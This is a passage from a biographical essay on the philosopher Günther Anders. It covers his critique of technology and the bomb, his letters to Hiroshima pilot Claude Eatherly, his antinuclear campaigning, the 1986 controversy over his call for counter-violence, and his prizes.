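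The essay caused a row in America in 1956, when the left-wing magazine *Dissent* printed part of it and accepted a hostile reply by Henry Pachter, a regular contributor. Anders complained that Pachter had called him both a highbrow and a Stalinist, and refused to answer. Marcuse suggested the defence that Anders had not alleged a conspiracy and that earlier popular culture could be progressive in a way that television was not. For example, Marcuse wrote, readers who imitated Goethe's Werther were at least imitating a protest.

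Marcuse had put a better objection to Anders the year before. He suggested that if a society satisfies more and more of people's needs, both false and real, its dishonest entertainment may give a true picture of it. Anders's distinction between the world and its phantom depends on a truer world outside the broadcast, but he says little about that world.

### *Waiting for Godot*

The essay on Beckett's play had appeared separately in 1954 as "Sein ohne Zeit" (Being without Time), a reversal of Heidegger's title *Being and Time*. In the play, two tramps, Vladimir and Estragon, wait by a road for a man called Godot, who does not come. Anders argued that the play is about the waiting, and that the many critics who asked whether Godot was God were asking the wrong question. The tramps have nothing to do and no reason to go on, yet they go on, and they conclude from their waiting that there must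 be something to wait for. In his view, they are incapable of nihilism.

Pollman calls the result a fable about humans without history, which explains its place in a book on technology. Anders told Plessner that the essay returned to the problems of his essay on Döblin. He believed that by the 1950s even people with jobs, like the unemployed, were being kept busy rather than acting, and time passed without leading anywhere. It is the least technical of the four essays and perhaps the best, because readers can check his interpretation against the text he discusses.

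### Blindness to the apocalypse

The last essay concerns the bomb, where the Promethean gap matters most. Anders's clearest example is killing. A man who murders one person can imagine what he has done and can mourn or repent. A bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people in a morning, but none of its members can imagine that many deaths, let alone mourn them. Because people feel less as the scale of their actions grows, the inhibition that might prevent a single murder is missing when the most lives are at stake.

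This limit may be very old, since nobody in the fourteenth century mourned the victims of the plague in proportion to their number. But nobody had caused the plague, whereas a few people can now cause deaths on that scale with a slight movement of the hand. Imagination may also be unnecessary, since a health official who cannot picture a hundred thousand deaths can still count them and order a vaccine. Anders's argument works better for someone ordered to kill, who needs a reason to refuse and for whom a number may not be enough.

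Anders called the resulting failure to grasp or fear what nuclear weapons can do "blindness to the apocalypse." Besides the gap, he found two causes. People brought up to believe in progress expect history to continue and improve, so they cannot conceive of its end. Modern work also trains them to do their part without asking about the product. A man who makes detonators, for example, has done his job well if they function. Anders called the workplace the birthplace of the conformist and used the Nazi term *Gleichschaltung*, forced coordination, for what happened to people there. He also connected Auschwitz with Hiroshima in this way, because in both cases many people had each done a small piece of work and hardly anyone had felt like a murderer.

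He also argued that the bomb was not a weapon in the ordinary sense, because a weapon is a means to an end, and even the bomb's smallest effect would be greater than any political or military aim. Pollman also points out that if nobody is left to remember the past, it will be as though it had never existed, and the dead will die a second time.

Anders thought the gap could be narrowed. He wanted people to stretch their imagination and feelings through deliberate exercise, as monks had once trained their souls, until they could grasp what they were able to do. He didn't explain in detail how to do this, and he was unhappy with the essay. As the book came out, he told Marcuse that he had toned down sensitive passages and that the rest now seemed so vague that it looked ignorant. Yet it drew the strongest response of the four essays, which suggests that his readers were less blind than he thought.

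### The second volume

In August 1959 Anders told Bloch that he was about to start on the second volume, which he had postponed to write a book about his journey to Japan. The second volume appeared in 1980, subtitled "On the Destruction of Life in the Age of the Third Industrial Revolution". By the third industrial revolution he meant the one that had enabled humanity to produce its own end. In most of the essays he declares something obsolete, such as work, privacy, history or malice.

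His view of technology had hardened. In 1956 he had called it our fate, and now he called it the subject of history, in which humans merely took part. He thought that rulers hardly needed ideologies any more, because everyday devices already shaped how people behaved. Fuchs reports that he also wrote that for humans, as for the rest of nature, to exist now meant to be raw material. He believed that no new epoch could follow the one that had begun in 1945, and that the reprieve could only be extended.

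In a new preface to the first volume, written in 1979, Anders took back part of his attack on television. Pictures of the Vietnam War had opened the eyes of millions of Americans and moved many to protest, and he now thought that seeing images was worse than seeing reality but better than seeing nothing. He also reportedly came to doubt that Promethean shame existed. If it doesn't exist, the first essay has no subject, but the main argument still stands, since people can fail to imagine what they make without feeling ashamed in front of it.

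### Objections

Many readers think Anders exaggerates. He admitted it in the introduction to the first volume and compared his method to a microscope, since some things are invisible unless enlarged. The comparison is only half convincing, because Anders's reader, unlike a scientist, doesn't know how strong the lens is. Dries says that readers have to recognise the exaggeration and allow for it, for instance when Anders writes of the "totalitarianism of devices". That is sensible advice, but readers must still decide how much of each claim to believe.

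A more serious charge is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own laws and society has to follow. Dawsey asks from a Marxist standpoint what has become of capital, competition and profit in the book, and who could resist if workers themselves long to be more like machines. Fuchs defends Anders. In his reading, society and technology shape each other, and Anders rejected both blind faith in progress and hostility to all machines. Anders did demand that philosophers find the exact point at which approval of a technology should turn into doubt or refusal, which supports this reading. But he also gave his critics good reason to complain by calling technology the subject of history. His practice was better than this formula, since he spent decades urging people to reject particular products, which makes sense only if they can.

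Critics also object to his "we". Anders writes that "we" can make hydrogen bombs, but in 1956 only two governments had tested one, and the people of the Marshall Islands, where the Americans tested theirs, had no say. His answer was that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. He is right that the danger threatens everyone, but not everyone is equally responsible for it. The collection *Utopia Inverted* (Müller and Mellor, 2019) includes an essay in which Christopher John Müller considers Anders's "we" alongside postcolonial criticism of "the human" and compares radioactive material with digital data, neither of which the senses can detect. In the main book Anders often doesn't specify which people he means, although he had been careful in the Döblin essay to say which people had lost their world.

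### Readers

The first volume sold well from the start. Anders told Plessner in August 1957 that it was selling "almost suspiciously well", and by 2000 it had reportedly sold about 140,000 copies. He was less pleased with the early reviewers, who praised him for things he had not said and never would say.

English readers had to wait much longer. The Beacon Press in Boston considered a volume of his essays but apparently dropped the plan by 1955 because a translator was so hard to find. In 1957 Anders received an English version of the book so wordy that he saw no resemblance to his original. Müller published a translation of the essay on shame in 2016, and the University of Minnesota Press published his translation of the whole first volume, which he edited with Dries, dated 2025. The second volume has not appeared in English. Anders never completed a planned third volume, although he published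 parts of it in an Austrian magazine from 1989.

The translation prompted several essays in 2026, including Dawsey's for American socialists and one by Clive Webb in the magazine *Philosophy Now*. Some of the new readers apply Anders's ideas to artificial intelligence. Elke Schwarz, in Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* (2026), suggests that Promethean shame may have made people want to build a thinking machine. In 2024 Dries, who runs a research centre on Anders in Freiburg, had warned against simply transferring Anders's ideas to the present. He said that Anders wrote about his own time, and that those who want to follow him should start from what puzzles them in theirs.

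## What did he do against nuclear weapons, and how was he honoured?

Anders was already campaigning against the bomb when he turned down the Berlin chair in August 1957. A month earlier the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had printed his "Gebote des Atomzeitalters" (Commandments in the Atomic Age), a set of rules for living with nuclear weapons. Harold Marcuse dates his involvement to 1954 and credits him and the journalist Robert Jungk with founding the antinuclear movement, which overstates their role. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and millions of Japanese signed petitions without prompting from Anders. In West Germany the movement grew large only in 1957 and 1958, after eighteen leading physicists had refused to work on nuclear weapons.

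Anders was in touch with some of these physicists, but he did not want to rely on their consciences. In a letter of July 1959, printed in Eatherly and Anders's *Burning Conscience* (1962), he wrote that most people refrain from killing a tiresome neighbour because they fear breaking a taboo, not because they love mankind. He wanted to make work on nuclear weapons just as shameful, so that even physicists without imagination would give it up. Political scientists now describe a taboo on using nuclear weapons, but building them never became shameful in the way Anders wanted.

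### Japan

In August 1958 Anders went to Tokyo as a delegate to the Fourth World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs. He also visited Kyoto, where he spoke to Buddhist priests, and then Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He published his diary of the journey as *Der Mann auf der Brücke* (The Man on the Bridge, 1959), named after a disfigured survivor who sang on a bridge in Hiroshima.

Anders was most troubled that the survivors he met blamed nobody. They talked about the bomb as if it had been an earthquake or a tidal wave. He admired their lack of hatred but could not understand how they could leave out the people responsible. He may have read too much into this. He was a foreign guest who depended on interpreters, and during the occupation American censors had restricted what the Japanese could publish about the bomb.

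### The "time of the end"

In February 1959 Anders held a seminar at the Free University in Berlin, where he might by then have been a professor. He wrote his "Thesen zum Atomzeitalter" (Theses for the Atomic Age) for the seminar. Like the "Commandments", the theses are short and meant for people who would never read his main book. The first commandment is to think "Atom" on waking, so as not to begin the day with the illusion that the world is stable. Others are to have the courage to be afraid, and not to leave the bomb to politicians and generals as if it were a matter for specialists.

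One of Anders's commandments adapts Kant, who had asked people to act only on maxims, or principles, that they could want everyone to follow. Anders asked them to own only things whose maxims they could adopt. He argued that the bomb can only annihilate people, so whoever keeps it has accepted annihilation as a principle. This includes an official in charge of nuclear weapons who examines his conscience and finds nothing particularly evil there.

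In his best-known argument, Anders held that people cannot unlearn how to destroy mankind. Even if they scrapped every bomb and burned the blueprints, someone could draw the blueprints again, so no treaty can bring back the age before 1945. He called the present age the "time of the end" because it can finish only with the "end of time", when nobody is left. People can only keep postponing that end. In the theses he concluded that the basic moral question had changed from how people should live to whether they would live at all. He called himself and his allies "anti-apocalyptics" because they announced the end in order to prevent it. *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014) quotes him as saying that he had published his words "in order to keep them from becoming true".

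The argument holds up well, though Anders makes too little of the difference between having bombs and being able to build them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990. It could build new ones, but that would take time, and others might notice and intervene. His point still holds if it is framed as one about risk. If the chance of a final war were one per cent a year, mankind would have about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century. Cutting the risk to a tenth of that would raise the chance to about 90 per cent, but the chance of survival would still fall with each further century. Disarmament is therefore very valuable, even though it is never finished.

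Bellafiore (2026), in *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World*, calls this condition "self-assured destruction" because it does not depend on any particular rivalry between states. He sees something similar in the warnings that employees of AI companies now give about their own products.

Anders was less consistent about experts. He insisted that nobody was more competent than anyone else to judge a possible end of the world. Yet Costello describes how Anders built a network of eminent scientists as correspondents, because the public listened to them and not to philosophers. This was sensible politics, but it strengthened the deference to experts that he was attacking.

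### The letters to Claude Eatherly

In the spring of 1959 Anders read an article in *Newsweek* about Claude Eatherly, a former air force major in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. On 6 August 1945 Eatherly had flown the weather plane *Straight Flush* over Hiroshima and radioed that the sky was clear enough for an attack. He did not drop the bomb. After the war he attempted suicide, forged cheques and held up shops, sometimes leaving without the money.

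Anders wrote to Eatherly on 3 June and told him that he was "guiltlessly guilty", because he had served as a screw in a machine without knowing what it would do, and that this could happen to anyone. The doctors spoke of a guilt complex, but Anders considered the guilt a sign of moral health. He argued that nobody can repent 200,000 deaths, so Eatherly was bound to fail, but that by trying he had proved that a man who once functioned as a screw could keep his conscience. Anders also believed that Eatherly committed offences people would at least recognise as crimes because they had praised him for the thing he felt guilty about.

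Eatherly answered warmly, and the two men exchanged letters for years. Anders suggested that Eatherly send a message to Hiroshima for the anniversary of the bombing. On 12 August Eatherly reported that "our" message was having an effect and enclosed a letter from thirty young women whom the bomb had scarred. They wrote that they felt no enmity towards him and regarded him as a victim of war like themselves. They must have heard about Eatherly from someone else, because they wrote on 24 July, only two days after Anders posted his proposed wording from Switzerland.

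When Bob Hope's production company offered to film Eatherly's life, Anders, who knew Hollywood, warned him against it. He feared that the studio would turn a real man into a harmless fictional character. But Anders also had a use for Eatherly. In his first letter he had told Eatherly that chance had made him a symbol and that his life was therefore no longer only his own business. Costello sees the correspondence as part of Anders's search for a moral example around whom a scattered movement could unite.

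Eatherly left the hospital without permission in October 1960. Anders, writing in veiled language through a third person, recommended a holiday in Mexico. The police caught Eatherly in Texas in December, and on 12 January 1961 a jury in Waco found that he needed psychiatric treatment. The next day Anders wrote an open letter to John F. Kennedy, who was about to become president. He compared the case to the Dreyfus affair, in which France had imprisoned an innocent Jewish officer, and asked for an international commission of psychiatrists to examine Eatherly.

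In June the Justice Department replied that the commitment was a matter for the Texas courts. Anders objected, with some reason, that Eatherly had been a voluntary patient when he left and had committed no crime while he was away. Anders was less careful when he told Kennedy in his open letter that Eatherly had given the signal for both atomic bombings. Other crews had scouted the weather for the attack on Nagasaki.

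Rowohlt published the letters in 1961 as *Off limits für das Gewissen* (Off Limits for the Conscience), and the English edition had a preface by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Newspapers in Poland, Japan and Brazil had already printed selections, according to The Spectator (1962). In a postscript for American readers, Anders wrote that Eatherly had escaped again and that the authorities were leaving him alone.

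### Was Eatherly's remorse real?

The American journalist William Bradford Huie attacked the whole story in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964). He portrayed Eatherly as an ordinary criminal with occasional bouts of schizophrenia, whose vanity had suffered when he returned to civilian life. In Huie's view, Eatherly had learned that strange crimes brought him attention and kept him out of prison, and only lawyers, psychiatrists and philosophers had connected them with Hiroshima. Ronnie Dugger, a journalist who knew Eatherly well, answered Huie in *Dark Star* (1967). Dugger accepted that guilt had played a part in the crimes, but saw both vanity and real concern in Eatherly's work for peace.

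The reviewer who compared all three books in Commentary's *The Eatherly Case* thought Dugger portrayed Eatherly most accurately. He complained that Anders had relied on unreliable magazine reports and Eatherly's even less reliable letters, and had made Eatherly a martyr without meeting him or checking the facts. He was almost as critical of Huie, who had paid 500 dollars for letters that gave him access to Eatherly's service records and then used them selectively. Huie revealed, for example, that Eatherly once cheated in an air force test, but Dugger showed that he did it in such an odd way that he was almost certain to be caught.

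Anders and Russell were wrong to treat Eatherly as a sane man whom the authorities had locked up for his opinions. Huie, Dugger and, by their accounts, Eatherly himself agreed that he had at times been out of his mind. Jungk was also wrong to write in his foreword that Eatherly left the United States in 1947 in disgust at its politics. Suri (2025) reports in *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on* that the air force had discharged him for cheating and that he had joined a group of adventurers who wanted to overthrow the Cuban government.

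Anne Harrington, a scholar of international relations whom Suri interviewed, nevertheless believes that Eatherly felt profound guilt. She says that of the roughly ninety people who took part in the two bombings, he was the only one who struggled with it for long and the only one who formally apologised to the Japanese. She acknowledges that people at the time also suspected him of just wanting attention.

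The letters cannot settle whether guilt led Eatherly to commit his crimes. Anders had explained the crimes to Eatherly before Eatherly mentioned them to him, so their later agreement is weak evidence. Anders also admitted to tidying Eatherly's English for publication. But he did not invent the remorse, since the doctors had spoken of a guilt complex before he wrote. Eatherly probably felt guilty about Hiroshima, but it is far less certain that he robbed shops for that reason.

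Anders had offered Eatherly as proof that people who act as part of a machine can recover their conscience, and that proof fails if Eatherly's remorse was not real. His argument that such people are responsible for what they do does not depend on what Eatherly felt.

### Eichmann's son

In his letter to Kennedy, Anders had called Eatherly the opposite of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and was then awaiting trial in Jerusalem. Eichmann said he had been only a small cog in the machinery, while Eatherly, who really had been one, insisted on his guilt. Anders was outraged when Eichmann's lawyer compared his client with the men who bombed Hiroshima. He pointed out that the airmen had reason to think they were committing an act of war, while Eichmann had spent years killing people whose deaths had no military purpose.

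In 1964 he published *Wir Eichmannsöhne* (We Sons of Eichmann), an open letter to Eichmann's son Klaus. He asked how people could have murdered millions as if they were running a factory. He gave the same two causes as in his main book: the Promethean gap and work that requires people only to function. He warned that both had persisted after Hitler, making everyone in that sense a child of Eichmann's world. Anders did not excuse the father, arguing that someone who tries and fails to picture the result of his work has been warned and can still refuse. He told Klaus that nobody is to blame for his origins and urged him to break with his father and join the struggle against nuclear weapons, but Klaus did not reply.

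Eichmann is a poor example of the theory. Anders himself had told Eatherly in 1961 that Eichmann had watched some of the killing, felt sick and gone back to work. Eichmann therefore did not need to imagine the killing. Historians who have studied the interviews he gave in Argentina in the 1950s describe him as a convinced Nazi who was proud of what he had done. Anders's account is a much better fit for the railway clerks who drew up the timetables.

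Anders visited Auschwitz in July 1966. He wrote that, standing before the heaps of hair, spectacles and suitcases, he had never been so ashamed of still being there as a Jew.

### Vietnam

In 1967 he was a juror on the tribunal that Russell had set up to investigate American war crimes in Vietnam. The jurors, who included Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir, met in Sweden and Denmark and found the United States guilty of aggression and genocide. They had no legal authority. The American historian Staughton Lynd had refused to join them because they meant to examine only one side's conduct.

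Anders followed this with *Visit Beautiful Vietnam* (1968), an alphabetical guide to the language Americans used to talk about the war. He had long distrusted harmless-sounding names. In the "Commandments" he had complained that the Americans called a hydrogen bomb explosion "Operation Grandpa". He thought such words helped people avoid imagining what they were doing.

He later claimed that the American embassy in Vienna considered him a "fraud" because of the tribunal. In another version, the ambassador used the word much earlier, when Anders explained why he would not return to America.

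Even so, he counted the Vietnam War among the few pleasing political experiences of his life. He had not expected a small, pre-industrial country to hold out against an enemy with a thousand times its industrial power. He might have drawn a lesson from this for his second volume, where he declared technology the subject of history.

### The debate on violence

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the fallout reached Austria within days. Anders, then eighty-three, had come to see every reactor as a kind of bomb. He responded with "Notstand und Notwehr" (State of Emergency and Self-Defence), an interview with an imaginary questioner.

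He argued that governments and companies were threatening everybody's life with their weapons and reactors, and that people under attack have a right to defend themselves, by force if necessary. He considered non-violent protest mere theatre, because demonstrators who fasted or gave flowers to policemen felt they had done something while the missiles and reactors remained. In a later text he declared, "with pain", that opponents of nuclear power would not shrink from killing those who put mankind in danger.

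The statements caused an uproar in West Germany, and in 1987 a collection of responses appeared as *Gewalt – ja oder nein* (Violence – Yes or No). Critics objected that violence would discredit the movement and give the far stronger state an excuse to crush it. They also asked how anyone could defend life by killing. Anders replied that he wanted peace as much as they did, but peace was the goal and not a method. He said he was calling only for counter-violence against people who were already using force, and only until the danger had passed.

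The reply is weak, above all by the standards of his own philosophy. Self-defence justifies force against an attacker when the force can stop the attack. But Anders had argued for thirty years that nuclear destruction is the work of thousands of people who each do a small part, rather than of a single attacker. If one of them died, another would take his place. He was also wrong that peaceful methods always failed. In 1978 Austrians voted in a referendum against starting up the finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their medium-range land-based missiles, although they kept tens of thousands of other warheads.

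Costello traces Anders's turn to violence partly to isolation. The protest movement was splitting into ever-changing groups, and he could no longer keep up with them.

### Prizes and refusals

Most of Anders's honours came after he turned seventy-five. He received the literature prize of the Bavarian Academy of Fine Arts in 1978, the Austrian State Prize for cultural journalism in 1979 and the City of Vienna's prize for journalism in 1980. Some lists call the Bavarian award the Thomas Mann Prize, a name it acquired later. Anders said he received such prizes because those who honoured him were "miserably informed" about his work.

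In 1983 Frankfurt gave Anders its Theodor W. Adorno Prize, and the mayor, Walter Wallmann, confused him with the novelist Günter Grass. Anders was too ill to travel and recorded his speech on video, so the audience saw him as what he had called a "phantom" in his criticism of television. He used the speech to warn against "a new and final Nagasaki". NATO was due to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany that autumn. Nagasaki was an apt example because the Americans bombed it three days after Hiroshima, when they had already seen what the first bomb did.

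In June 1985 he refused the Andreas Gryphius Prize, which an association of Germans expelled from eastern Europe awarded for preserving the "East German" cultural heritage. He explained in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* that his parents were Berliners who had worked in Breslau for a time, that his birth there was a ridiculous accident, and that it would be indecent to accept a reward for it eighty-three years later. He also said he could hardly call himself a German author, since for decades he had written only about global problems. A year later he turned down a conference in his honour that the government of Lower Austria planned to help pay for. Austria had just elected Kurt Waldheim president, although Waldheim had concealed parts of his wartime service in the German army.

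Anders left Vienna's Jewish community after it asked him to defend Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon. He kept writing despite decades of painful arthritis and published more than fifty pieces in the Viennese magazine *Forum*.

In 1992 the German Academy for Language and Literature awarded him its Sigmund Freud Prize for academic prose. The University of Vienna reportedly offered him an honorary doctorate in the same year, and he refused it. The university's archive cannot find the file, so his reasons are uncertain, but he had never liked the university. In 1963 he had called it entirely "black", meaning conservative and Catholic, and it had taken hardly any notice of him in the forty years he had lived nearby. He died in a Viennese nursing home on 17 December 1992, aged ninety, and the city gave him a grave of honour in the Hernals cemetery.
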